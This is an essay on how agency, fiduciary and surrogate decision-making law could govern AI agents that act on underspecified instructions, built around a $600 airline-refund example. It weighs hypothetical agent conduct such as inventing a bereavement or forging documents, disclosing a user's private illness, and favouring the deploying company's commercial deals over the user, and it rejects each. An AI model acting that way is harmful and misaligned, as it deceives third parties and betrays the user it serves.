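# Acting as the principal would have wanted: what surrogate, agency and fiduciary law offer AI agents

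## What does it mean to act for someone who left things unsaid?

A lawyer settles a client's claim, a daughter decides whether surgeons should operate on her unconscious father, and a trustee invests money that a child will one day inherit. People who act for others in these ways face choices that nobody foresaw, and courts have developed standards for making them over several centuries. AI agents now search, write, buy and negotiate on behalf of users, often with only a sentence or two of instruction. Lawyers and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether the older standards can determine what an AI agent may do where the user said nothing.

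### Principals, agents, surrogates and fiduciaries

In law, an agent acts for a principal, who may be a person or an organisation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American common law, contains the standard definition: the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, add that the agent can change the principal's legal relations with outsiders, so a contract the agent signs may bind her. They also warn that the legal definition may not cover everything called an "agent" in business or academia.

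In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) use "agent" in the computer scientist's sense, for an artificial system that changes its surroundings in pursuit of an objective. Unlike a human agent, such a system does not agree to serve anyone, and it does not face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct. Riedl and Desai still think agency law is worth consulting, because it reflects the longest experience anyone has of appointing representatives and living with the results.

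An agent is also a fiduciary, someone the law requires to use entrusted power loyally and carefully for someone else. Trustees, executors and company directors are fiduciaries too. Not all fiduciaries take orders from the people they serve. Phyllis Taite (2025), reviewing James Toomey's article *Fiduciary Standards* for the online law journal Jotwell, describes a trustee who follows the terms set by the settlor (the person who created the trust) and may pay little attention to the beneficiary's particular wishes.

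A surrogate decides for someone who has lost, or never had, the capacity to decide. Most of the law and ethics on surrogates comes from medicine. Under the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should turn first to the person the patient appointed, and otherwise to a relative or someone else close to the patient.

### Goals, means and the list nobody can write

Lawyers have a rule for separating a client's goals from the means of reaching them. Under the Massachusetts Rules of Professional Conduct's *Scope of representation and allocation of authority between client and lawyer*, the client decides the purposes of the case, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional duties, and she alone decides whether to settle. The lawyer consults her on means and may take the steps she has impliedly authorised. Goals and means are hard to separate fully, because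 people also care about means for their own sake. Someone who wants her money back usually also wants to get it without embarrassment, and would not think to mention it.

She could not cover all her limits by writing them down. If she adds "and don't lie", she still has not settled whether the agent may leave out an awkward fact, exaggerate the inconvenience she suffered, or let a clerk go on believing something false. Each answer would need more words, which would raise further questions. She would also have to foresee the means the agent might use, when one reason to employ an agent is that it may find means she had not thought of.

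Riedl and Desai argue that it is impractical, and perhaps impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour or every constraint for a complex system in a complex environment. They see this difficulty in both computer science and law. Computer scientists call a goal an incomplete objective when it does not rule out all the bad ways of reaching it. Among the real mishaps Riedl and Desai mention is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. In law the omission can be innocent, as when a principal asks for a document to go by overnight mail and names no carrier. Agency law handles such gaps partly through what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, and partly through the duty of loyalty, which in theory spares the principal from spelling everything out. In both fields, an instruction can have unstated limits on the means of carrying it out.

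### A $600 refund

A traveller tells an AI agent to recover the $600 she paid for an airline ticket. She does not say how. The agent can reach her messages and files, and it has four routes open to it:

- (a) argue from the airline's published rules;
- (b) reveal her illness, which is real and which she has kept private;
- (c) invent a bereavement;
- (d) accept a $750 voucher, although she has said that she will not fly with this airline again.

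According to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds* page, an airline must refund the fare if the passenger turns down the alternatives after it cancels a flight, or after it changes a domestic flight to leave at least three hours early or arrive at least three hours late (six for an international flight). It owes nothing to the holder of a non-refundable ticket who stays at home while the flight runs on schedule. Suppose the traveller's case is somewhere in between, so that route (a) gives her a decent but uncertain argument, since otherwise the other three routes would tempt few people.

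Routes (b) and (c) correspond to exceptions that airlines make. American Airlines' *Bereavement and Critical Illness Exception Requests* (2024), a page for travel agencies, allows refund requests after the death of the customer, a travelling companion or an immediate family member. The claimant must send a death certificate or an obituary, plus proof of the relationship if the deceased was family. With an airline like that, inventing a funeral would soon require a forged document. Refunds for illness are harder to get, because American Airlines no longer accepts a doctor's note and considers only some critical illnesses, with supporting documents. The traveller could therefore disclose private medical information and still be refused.

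As for (d), airlines may offer vouchers instead of cash. If an airline owes a refund, it must tell the passenger so, and the voucher must stay valid for at least five years. An agent that accepts a voucher may be giving up cash the passenger was entitled to.

### Three standards and what they seem to allow

Under *substituted judgment*, someone who decides for another person tries to make the decision that the other person would have made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases the standard on respect for autonomy, reasoning that if we ought to defer to people's own choices while they can make them, we ought to reconstruct those choices when they cannot. The evidence is specific to the person, and in medicine it includes their earlier statements, views about how to live, and attitudes to sickness and treatment.

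Under the *best interests* standard, the decision-maker chooses what is good for the person. Its moral basis is beneficence, and the usual test has been what a "reasonable" person would want in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test can be more specific to the individual, because much of what benefits people is getting what they themselves value.

The third standard is *loyalty within the law*. An agent acts for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, but has a duty to obey instructions only when they are lawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to build AI agents this way, so that they would refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve their users.

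Applied to the refund, the standards give roughly these results:

| Standard | (a) Argue from the rules | (b) Reveal the illness | (c) Invent a bereavement | (d) Take the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | Yes | Only if she would have revealed it | Only if she would have lied | No |
| Best interests | Yes | Perhaps, if the money outweighs the loss of privacy | Probably not, given the risk to her | Perhaps, on a generic view; no, if her own wishes count |
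| Loyalty within the law | Yes | Only if she has authorised it | No | No |

The entries under (c) are odd because the wrong done to the airline counts directly against the route only under loyalty within the law. Substituted judgment, taken by itself, provides no reason against lying beyond the traveller's own objections, and if she cheerfully cheats airlines, it favours the lie. Best interests leads to "probably not" because the airline might detect the forgery, refuse the claim and call the police. Without the risk of detection, most of that objection disappears.

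Route (d) separates the standards in another way. A reasonable customer might well prefer a $750 travel voucher to $600 in cash, particularly with five years to use it, but the voucher is worth almost nothing to this traveller. A decision-maker who considers what a reasonable customer would want could therefore accept the voucher, while one who considers what she would want would not. This difference shrinks as "best interests" gives more weight to her own outlook.

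An AI agent might also put the interests of the company behind it ahead of its user's. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and pays the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. An AI agent that favoured the airline's voucher because of a similar deal would be disloyal to the traveller, even if the traveller never found out.

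Route (b) is not easy to classify. The American Law Institute's text forbids an agent to use or pass on the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. That wording does not settle this case, because the purpose here is the traveller's own refund. Lawyers work under a stricter rule. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) bars a lawyer from revealing anything about a client's case unless the client consents, the work impliedly authorises the disclosure, or one of a few listed exceptions applies. Under either rule, much depends on what the traveller has permitted or would permit.

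### Whose permission counts

Imagine that the AI agent does put routes (b) and (c) to her, and that she says yes to both. For (b) her answer changes everything. The secret was hers, the limit protected only her, and once she agrees the agent may write to the airline about her health. This is a waivable limit. For (c) her answer changes nothing that matters. The false claim would take money from the airline by deception, and the airline has not agreed to that. The rule against it is a limit owed to others, and a principal cannot lift it on their behalf. (The limit in (d) is waivable too: she may decide that $750 is worth swallowing her annoyance for.)

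A simple "yes" does not always waive a limit, though. DeMott and Tan explain that a principal's consent excuses what would otherwise be disloyalty only if it concerns a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction, and only if the agent has disclosed the material facts she did not already know. If the same conditions governed route (b), a line in the terms of service she accepted months ago, allowing the software to "share personal data as needed", would be a poor basis for sending her medical records to an airline. The software would have to tell her which papers the airline wants and how rarely such requests succeed.

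Whether the principal can waive a limit depends on whom it protects. American Airlines will also consider the critical illness of a travelling companion, so the private illness might be that of the friend who was to fly with the traveller. The traveller's consent would then not be enough, and the agent would need the friend's. A client's wish for secrecy also does not always outweigh other people's needs. The North Dakota Courts' rule requires a lawyer to reveal what is reasonably necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

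The law does not follow the distinction everywhere. According to Taite's account of Toomey in Jotwell, the core duties in trust law, such as the ban on self-dealing, are mandatory, although a trustee may sell his own assets to the trust if the beneficiary or a court approves the sale beforehand. The duties to inform the beneficiary and to account to her are waivable, and the settlor may modify them. So the person who can waive a duty is sometimes not the person it protects.

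### Principals who can answer and principals who cannot

A surrogate steps in because the patient cannot decide, whereas an ordinary agent's authority generally depends on the principal being able to. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual can be a principal only if she has the capacity to do the act herself. If she loses that capacity, the agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared her incapable. She can prevent this with a written instrument that continues the authority after she loses capacity, or that starts it only then. People use the same device to appoint someone in advance to make their medical decisions. While she has capacity, she can answer questions, correct mistakes and, with narrow exceptions, dismiss the agent at any time, whatever they had agreed.

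A surrogate's wrong guess has no such remedy, so other people have to check the surrogate's decisions. The AMA Code of Medical Ethics directs doctors to consult an ethics committee or a similar body when a surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have chosen, could not reasonably be in the patient's interest, or mainly serves someone else.

This difference matters when we apply a standard from one setting to the other. Taite reports that Toomey treats substituted judgment as the default for pure agency, best interests as the standard for trustees, and a blend of the two as the standard for lawyers and doctors. But asking what the principal would have chosen is different when the agent can phone her. A human agent who guesses wrongly will usually find out and guess better next time, while the daughter deciding for her unconscious father may never learn whether she was right.

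Some cases fall in between. Capacity varies with the decision. A patient who cannot weigh up a complicated operation may still manage everyday matters well, and the AMA's guidance is to involve such patients as far as possible even when they have appointed a surrogate. A fully capable principal may also be out of reach. The traveller could tell the AI agent in ten seconds that she would rather lose $600 than discuss her health with an airline. But she may be asleep when an offer comes in, and the US Department of Transportation allows airlines to set a deadline for accepting a new flight. If the voucher had a midnight deadline, the AI agent would be in something like a surrogate's position for a few hours, except that the traveller would wake up in the morning and read what it had done.

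## How does agency law read an instruction that is silent about means?

A human agent facing that midnight deadline would have to work out how much the traveller's one sentence permits, which lawyers would treat as a question of *actual authority*. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must also accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what she has communicated to the agent through words or conduct.

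Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, splits the rule into two tests. The agent's belief about what the principal wants must be reasonable, and it must rest on something the principal manifested. A nephew who manages his aunt's affairs may correctly believe that she would be happier without her piano, but he has no authority to sell it if she has never said or done anything to suggest that she wants it sold.

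The agent's belief must be reasonable at the time of the act, which may be long after the instruction. Authority can therefore end without anyone withdrawing it. Under another Restatement rule, it ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If a homeowner tells a builder on Monday to buy roof tiles for her house, and the house burns down on Tuesday, the builder should not buy the tiles on Wednesday if he knows about the fire.

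### From the words to the means

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* prints in full, authorizes an agent to do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives. Lawyers call authority for what she expressly directed *express authority*, and authority for the necessary and incidental acts *implied authority*. In Open Casebook's examples, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Someone told to repair the brakes need not ask which socket to use, but may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. An auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

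Implied authority leaves the agent some room for judgment. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who allows up to $100 for sending a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. The agent can use UPS for $95 or the US Postal Service for $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, they think it would probably be reasonable for the agent to pay the extra $20 for UPS. An agent that spent $150 would probably have to cover the $50 over the limit itself.

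Events can also change what the principal implies. Riedl and Desai suggest that an instruction to buy groceries, including eggs, might carry an unspoken term such as "at the best cost". If an outbreak of bird flu makes eggs very expensive, that term no longer settles whether the agent should pay the high price or come home without a staple food. They compare actual authority to what computer scientists call a specification, the statement of what a system is supposed to do. In this comparison, implied authority covers part of what the specification leaves out.

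The principal's words also need interpreting, and section 2.02 sets an order of priority for doing so. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. If a restaurant owner always says "the good fish" when she means turbot, a buyer who knows this has to look for turbot, even if a stranger would understand the phrase differently. If the agent knows of no such meaning, the test is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand, given the context, the circumstances of which the agent has notice, and the agent's fiduciary duty. The agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must likewise fit what the principal has manifested and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances that created the agency.

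This order protects the principal from an agent that relies on her literal wording when it knows she meant something else, and it protects the agent from being held to a meaning it had no way of knowing. It also means that the same instruction can give two agents different authority, since a secretary of twenty years has notice of far more than a temp who started this morning. An AI agent with access to years of its user's messages is more like the secretary, at least for the messages it has actually read.

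An illustration in the Restatement, which Open Casebook sets as an exercise, shows how an agent's knowledge of her principal's wishes can limit even an act the principal asked for. Pat, a photographer, authorises her business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes that she may not bind Pat in any other way. A magazine then sends a cheque with a statement on the back that endorsing it releases any claims Pat has against the magazine. Although Pat asked Anne to endorse cheques, Anne knows that her authority does not extend to giving up Pat's claims. Under the test in section 2.02, she therefore has no actual authority to release them.

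### Acts that silence does not authorise

The American Law Institute publishes official comments alongside its rules. Comment h to section 2.02 concerns acts with serious consequences for the principal, and it applies even where she has left the agent some discretion. Abramson (2012), in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc*, an opinion for Kentucky's highest court, quotes it at length. The comment describes three types of act that a reasonable agent should assume the principal does not intend to authorise:

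- crimes and torts (a tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or negligence, for which the victim can sue);
- acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage;
- lawful acts whose legal consequences for the principal are significant and separate from the transaction she asked for, such as giving a lender a security interest in her property.

Under the comment's test for acts with separate legal consequences, the agent should consider whether someone with the principal's situation, interests and objectives would be likely to *anticipate* such an act, given what she told the agent to do. This differs from asking whether she would approve. A principal might well agree to mortgage her warehouse if somebody explained the reasons, and still be astonished to learn that her purchasing agent had done it.

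Comment h is a presumption about what principals want. For crimes and torts, this means that an agent told to "get the money back" cannot treat the lack of a ban on forgery as permission to forge. If the principal does want the forgery, a separate rule applies, under which an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions.

*Ping* shows how much the presumption can matter. In 1998 Alma Duncan signed a power of attorney, a document appointing her daughter as her agent. It let the daughter do "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever" that was necessary, and it was to be construed liberally. It then mentioned property, money and medical care. In 2006, after Mrs Duncan had a stroke, her daughter moved her into a nursing home and signed a stack of papers there without reading them, including an agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. According to its heading,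 signing the agreement was not a condition of admission. Mrs Duncan died about six months later, her daughter sued the home's owners and operators for negligence, and they invoked the agreement.

The court held that the daughter had no authority to sign the optional arbitration agreement. Abramson wrote that waiving a person's right to go to court has separate and significant legal consequences, and that courts should not lightly infer authority to do it. She read the sweeping phrases as covering only what was needed to manage Mrs Duncan's property and medical care, and neither required the agreement.

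Maryland's highest court had reached a similar result in *Dickerson v. Longoria* (Greene, 2010), where there was no written power of attorney. Carter Bradley had for years let Carman Dickerson, with whom he lived, deposit his cheques and deal with his doctors. The trial judge concluded that she had general authority to change his legal relations. The high court reversed, holding that Bradley's acquiescence had given her, at most, authority over his health care and money, and that signing away a jury trial was neither a medical nor a financial decision.

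Necessity can change the answer. Abramson notes that where a nursing home made arbitration a condition of admission, courts in Tennessee and Georgia held that authority over health care included authority to agree to it. The daughter's signature on an identical document could therefore be authorised or unauthorised depending on whether her mother could have had the bed without it. (Courts do not all draw the line there. A New Mexico appeal court accepted even an optional agreement.)

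The reasoning in *Ping* is open to objection. Mrs Duncan had written that her list of specific powers should not limit the general one, and it is hard to see what more she could have added except a mention of lawsuits. The court relied partly on an older Restatement rule that naming particular acts tends to show that the principal did not intend a more general authority. Under that rule, someone who adds helpful examples to an instruction may unintentionally narrow it.

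Later decisions tested how far the presumption could go. The National Law Review describes a Kentucky appeal, decided soon after *Ping*, over a power of attorney that set no limits on its scope or objectives. The judges found no reasonable reading that excluded arbitration, so they held that the agent could agree to it. On that approach, a principal can overcome the presumption by granting enough in general terms, without listing every surprising act. The Kentucky Supreme Court was later stricter, requiring a clear statement in the power of attorney before an agent could agree to arbitration. The US Supreme Court reversed a ruling that rested on this requirement alone. According to the Kentucky Supreme Court's later account, the US Supreme Court asked the state's judges in a companion case whether their reading of the document stood independently of the requirement. The judges could therefore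 still apply ordinary interpretation to what the principal had written.

### Loyalty as the benchmark

People who agree on these rules can still disagree about what a particular instruction meant. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the third Restatement, addresses this problem in a 2014 chapter, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*. She argues that loyalty is the benchmark for interpreting instructions, and that the agent should act as the principal would have acted at that moment.

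DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for her. The principal keeps control and can send new instructions while the work is under way. But her instructions give her little control if the agent may interpret them however it likes. Loyal interpretation extends her control to situations she did not foresee.

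In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone says, "Shew the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, since his protest is a fair account of what he meant even if he never thought about gambling. Unstated limits are often like this. A principal may never have considered a certain method, and it would be a mistake for her agent to conclude that she therefore left it open.

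DeMott works through a series of examples, several of them odd, and they pull in different directions.

Even a clear prohibition can leave some cases unsettled, and the agent should resolve them by considering the principal's purpose. An order to "buy no more horses" does not settle whether the agent should pay for a horse he has already agreed to buy, or whether he may accept a dealer's offer of a pony for the owner's small daughter. The agent has to consider why the owner gave the order. If the stable is full, the owner will not want a pony either, but if the owner was worried about racehorses that never win, a pony may be acceptable.

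An instruction's silence can leave room for more action as well as less. Suppose a patrol ordered to scout and return comes upon an unguarded enemy general, whom nobody expected it to meet. The commander would very probably seize the chance, so a patrol that walked past the general would obey its orders but let the commander down. However, the commander may know something the patrol does not, perhaps that the general is on his way to negotiate a surrender. An agent that acts on an unexpected opportunity relies on its own view of the situation, and it should trust that view less the more harm a mistake would do.

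The cobra example is about discretion. An agent has $100,000 to spend as it sees fit and spends part of it on cobras. The purchase is within the budget, but the agent must also use its discretion to serve the principal's objectives rather than its own. Cobras may be an excellent buy for a zoo that is planning a reptile house, but not for a principal who the agent knows is terrified of snakes or who has no conceivable use for them.

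Those other objectives may be admirable. DeMott imagines an agent who sells to a charitable buyer while knowing that the principal has a slight preference the other way. The sale might do the principal almost no harm and do a good deal of good, and many people will sympathise with the agent. On DeMott's approach the agent is still wrong, because the principal was entitled to act on her preference, however slight. If agents could override weak preferences for good causes, a principal could not safely employ an agent without first learning his opinions about such causes. An agent who thinks the charity deserves the sale can tell her so and let her decide.

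An agent can also betray the principal while doing exactly what she said. If an owner tells her agent to accept the highest offer that arrives by Friday, and he accepts it knowing that the bidder is bankrupt, he has not disobeyed her, but he has no defense to a charge of disloyalty. Literal compliance is some evidence that an agent understood the instruction, but it does not excuse him when he knows that the result will defeat the instruction's purpose.

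In the last example, an employee of Zoo, Inc. doubts an order from a superior. The principal is the company, which can give instructions only through people. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent's duty to obey covers lawful instructions from people the principal has designated, so the employee should normally treat the superior's order as the company's. But the employee owes loyalty to Zoo, Inc., not to the superior. If the order seems to serve the superior's own purposes or to rest on a mistake, the employee has reason to check with the superior or with someone else who can speak for the company. An employee who instead did what seemed best for the animals would be substituting a private opinion for the company's decision.

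### Taking on the principal's ends

DeMott describes the perspective from which an agent should read instructions. Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, goes further, proposing that every fiduciary's core duty is to adopt the principal's goals as their own. He argues against legal scholars who treat fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which the parties would have chosen if bargaining cost nothing, and who therefore think the parties can generally bargain them away. Laby accepts that many fiduciary duties are negotiable but thinks no contract can remove the core.

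Laby takes the idea from Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty prescribes or forbids a definite act. Kant's example is the duty not to borrow money by promising to repay it when one knows one cannot. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves open what to do about it and how much. Laby classes the fiduciary's duty as imperfect. Unlike a repairer, who has not done the job if the machine is still broken, a lawyer may have served the client faithfully even if she loses the case.

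As a rule for reading instructions, this comes close to DeMott's benchmark. The fiduciary interprets each instruction to further the purposes it knows or should know the principal has, and may not exploit a loophole for its own benefit or a third party's. Laby gives two practical reasons, which are that the principal does not bear the risk of the agent taking advantage of an ambiguity and that she needs a much shorter set of instructions.

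Laby also sees a difficulty in how courts enforce the duty to adopt the principal's ends, since nobody can force another person to have an end. He suggests that a judge can compare the defendant's conduct with that of someone who had adopted those ends. He discusses *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), in which a shareholder complained that the owner of the Chicago Cubs was losing money by refusing to hold baseball games at night. The court suggested that it might disagree with the decision, but it found for the owner because he could have been acting for the good of the company, for instance by protecting the neighbourhood around the ballpark. This method suits software rather well, because we can compare an AI agent's conduct with that of a loyal person who had the same information without first settling the hard question of whether the agent can have an end in Kant's sense.

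An agent devoted to its principal's ends may disregard the principal's limits. Laby remarks in a footnote that a highly detailed agreement can be undesirable, because the fiduciary may decide to ignore some items as unimportant, or as accidental obstacles to the principal's larger goal. An agent that treats the refund as the traveller's only end would ignore an instruction such as "do not phone my mother about this" for the same reason. On the better reading of Laby, the traveller has several ends. She wants her privacy and a clear conscience as well as the $600, and an agent that takes on her ends has to take on all three.

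### Custom, correction and hints

In practice the approach relies partly on custom. We know that an auctioneer may accept bids because everybody knows roughly what auctioneers do. An agent in an established trade can fill most gaps in its instructions by doing the usual thing. AI agents that pursue refunds don't belong to such a trade. If the usual thing comes to mean whatever most AI agents do, custom will reflect the choices of the companies that build them, which users may never have agreed to or even noticed.

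Businesses that employ human agents already shape the terms in this way. DeMott describes auction houses whose contracts let them consult experts about a painting over the seller's objections, and cancel a sale if they decide in good faith that they may be liable to the buyer. An auction house exercising these rights is not acting as the seller's fiduciary, and it may act against her instructions and to her detriment. But if an agreement creates an agency relationship in substance, a clause disclaiming all fiduciary duties will not remove them.

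The other support is the principal's ability to correct the agent. If she dislikes what the agent did, she can say so, and from then on the agent knows what she means. This works well for a clerk whose employer sees the letters before they go out. It works less well when an agent takes hundreds of small steps that nobody reads, and it does not work at all for an act that no one can undo, such as an AI agent's email telling the airline about the traveller's illness.

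A principal's failure to correct an agent can also cause trouble, because it can give the agent authority. Greene's opinion in *Dickerson* notes that actual authority may arise from a principal's acquiescence, although an agent cannot enlarge it by the agent's own acts alone. Bradley knew that Dickerson was handling his cheques, so his silence was some evidence that he acquiesced. Silence from a user who has never seen the activity log is very weak evidence, and an AI agent should not count it as approval.

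Hints are harder to interpret. Suppose a sales manager writes that no client dinner may cost more than $50. When a salesman returns with a $200 bill and a signed contract, the manager grins and pays. The salesman now has good reason to think the written limit is not the real one. Under section 2.02 he may be right, because the meaning he knows the manager gives the rule takes priority over its ordinary meaning. It would be perverse to hold him to $50 when both of them know that the manager doesn't mean it.

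Yet the same priority lets a principal authorise with a hint what she would be ashamed to put in writing, and it tempts an agent to see hints that nobody gave. A salesman on commission, for example, will see encouragement in remarks that a salaried one would ignore. Agency law has no formula for deciding when a hint gives authority. The closest thing is Abramson's remark in *Ping* that courts should not lightly infer authority for a serious act, which it seems sensible to apply to hints as well. A hint may be enough to authorise an expensive dinner, but it should not be enough to authorise forging an invoice or giving away someone's medical history.

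In the refund case, "recover the $600" gives the AI agent implied authority for route (a), since arguing from the airline's rules is an ordinary step towards getting the money. Her silence does not authorise the agent to invent a bereavement, because that falls under the presumption against crimes and torts. The agent should let the voucher's midnight deadline pass, because a voucher is not the $600 she asked for and the agent knows she will not fly with this airline again. Authority for route (b) depends on what the agent has noticed. If her messages show that she has kept the illness from almost everyone, a reasonable agent would not believe that she wants it to tell an airline. If she mentioned the illness to the airline herself last week and asked whether it would help her claim, the agent could reasonably raise it again.

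## What does substituted judgment ask, and does the question have an answer?

Agency law would not let the nephew sell his aunt's piano just because he had guessed her wishes correctly. Suppose she then has a severe stroke and a court puts him in charge of her affairs. Where substituted judgment governs, he may sell the piano if she would have chosen to, even if she never mentioned selling it. He therefore has to work out what she would have chosen, although she never made the choice. Courts have been trying to do this for about two hundred years, and they have not always been clear about what they were trying to find out.

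### From estates to operating theatres

The first cases were about money. As Phillips and Wendler explain in *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), English courts could once use the property of a person who had lost capacity only for that person's own benefit. They had to turn away close relatives in need, even when the owner would plainly have helped them. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the court found a way round this rule when it authorised a gift from the estate of a man named Hinde to someone he had no duty to support. It justified the gift by putting itself as nearly as possible in Hinde's place and acting on the motives that would have moved him.

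*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) summarises the legal scholar L. Harmon's history of these cases. Relatives typically wanted a share of the estate's "surplus income", meaning whatever it earned beyond its owner's basic needs. Judges sometimes considered what the particular owner would have done, and sometimes what any reasonable person in his condition would have done. The reasonable-person test took much less evidence. Courts later extended the doctrine to people who had never had capacity, and then to decisions about their bodies.

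In one of those decisions, *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky voted four to three to allow a kidney transplant from Jerry Strunk to his brother Tommy. Tommy, 28, was dying of kidney disease, and Jerry, 27, was the only suitable donor in the family. Jerry lived in a state institution and had a mental age of about six. The majority cited *Whitbread* and described substituted judgment as covering everything that touches a ward's well-being. But they relied on a finding that Jerry depended on Tommy emotionally and would suffer more from losing him than from losing a kidney, and they made no real attempt to work out what Jerry would have decided.

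That is an argument about Jerry's best interests. It fits badly with imagining a Jerry who could decide for himself, because that Jerry would probably not have depended on Tommy in the same way. The dissenting judges also doubted that Jerry would benefit. Judge Steinfeld called opinions about psychological trauma nebulous at best, and pointed out that surgeons could use a kidney from a dead donor, although with worse odds.

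One night in April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods. She never regained awareness, and her father asked for authority to have her respirator disconnected. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware of her condition and soon to return to it. The judges had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the treatment, even if that meant she would die.

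Imagining a lucid interval is a more careful thought experiment than asking "what if she were competent?" Taken literally, that question is about a Karen Quinlan who could breathe for herself and so had nothing to decide. The lucid interval keeps her prognosis the same and adds only her knowledge of it.

Witnesses reported that, when talking about other people who were terminally ill, she had firmly opposed being kept alive in that way. The court found these remarks too remote and impersonal to carry much weight, and could not discern her choice from them. Yet it allowed her guardian and family to give their best judgment of what she would choose, if her doctors saw no reasonable possibility of her recovering awareness and a hospital ethics committee agreed. The judges were reassured by their belief that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way.

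### How much evidence is enough?

Other courts have been less willing to trust the family. After a car crash in January 1983, Nancy Cruzan went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes and was left in a persistent vegetative state. She breathed on her own but was fed through a tube, and doctors thought she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. A trial judge agreed, partly because at 25 she had told a housemate, in a "somewhat serious" conversation, that if sick or injured she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court reversed the decision. It considered the remark unreliable and required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, a stricter test than in most civil disputes.

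In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn. Its main argument was that if a hospital wrongly continues treatment, the mistake might still be corrected, because medicine may advance or new facts may emerge, whereas wrongly stopping treatment is irreversible. A state may therefore place more of the risk of error on those who want to stop. The majority accepted that the rule might have defeated wishes that Cruzan had not fully expressed. It also held that a state need not accept the judgment of close relatives, however loving, without substantial proof that their views reflected the patient's. LSU Law's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling* compares the strict standard with the ban on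 oral testimony about wills, where the one person who could contradict the witnesses is dead.

So *Cruzan* concerns how sure a decision-maker must be and leaves open what they must be sure of. A surrogate usually has several kinds of evidence. According to *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (Kerr and Gruben, 2019), the law usually puts first the wishes a patient expressed while she had capacity, then her known values and beliefs, and turns to her best interests only if neither is known.

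Express statements seldom fit the situation exactly, though they seem the safest guide. Cruzan's remark, for example, did not mention feeding tubes. A statement can also go out of date. Under *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (Massachusetts, 1981), a preference that someone expressed while presumably competent deserves great weight. The exceptions are when the judge finds that the person lacked capacity for that decision at the time, or that on reflection the person would not follow the preference in their changed circumstances.

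Past conduct can be better evidence than words. In *In re duPont* (1963), guardians asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to let them make large gifts from a ward's fortune to his children and grandchildren. The gifts followed a plan that the ward had meant to carry out before he lost capacity. The evidence is rarely this clear. The patient in *Matter of Spring* kicked nurses and pulled the dialysis needles out of his arm, which might show that he did not want to live on dialysis, or only that he was confused and the needles hurt. He had expressed no relevant wish while competent, and his wife and son could offer only their opinion that he would want to stop.

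Values are easier to find, because almost everyone who has lived an adult life has shown what matters to them. Phillips and Wendler mention people who prize independence, their families' interests, or fighting on against long odds. But a value may not settle the decision. A daughter may know that her mother prized independence and still not know whether her mother would accept three months of painful rehabilitation for an even chance of walking again.

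### The man who had never chosen

Joseph Saikewicz had left none of this evidence. He was 67, had a mental age of under three, communicated by gestures and grunts, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed an invariably fatal form of leukaemia. Chemotherapy gave him a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months. It would also make him much sicker at first, and because he was strong and would not understand the intravenous lines, staff would probably have to restrain him. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain.

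Most patients who can choose for themselves take the chemotherapy. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did not think this settled the matter. Other patients know why they are in pain, and hope makes it tolerable. For a worthwhile comparison, the court suggested, one would have to tell people only that something strange and painful was about to happen to them, in unfamiliar surroundings and perhaps under restraint, for the sake of benefits they could not comprehend. How many would agree to that? (The court thought the majority's view more useful in Quinlan's case, because anyone with such massive brain damage would be in much the same state.)

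The court then defined the right decision as the one the person would make if competent, "but taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". It concluded that Saikewicz would have declined the treatment, and it approved the order to withhold it. He had died without pain the previous September.

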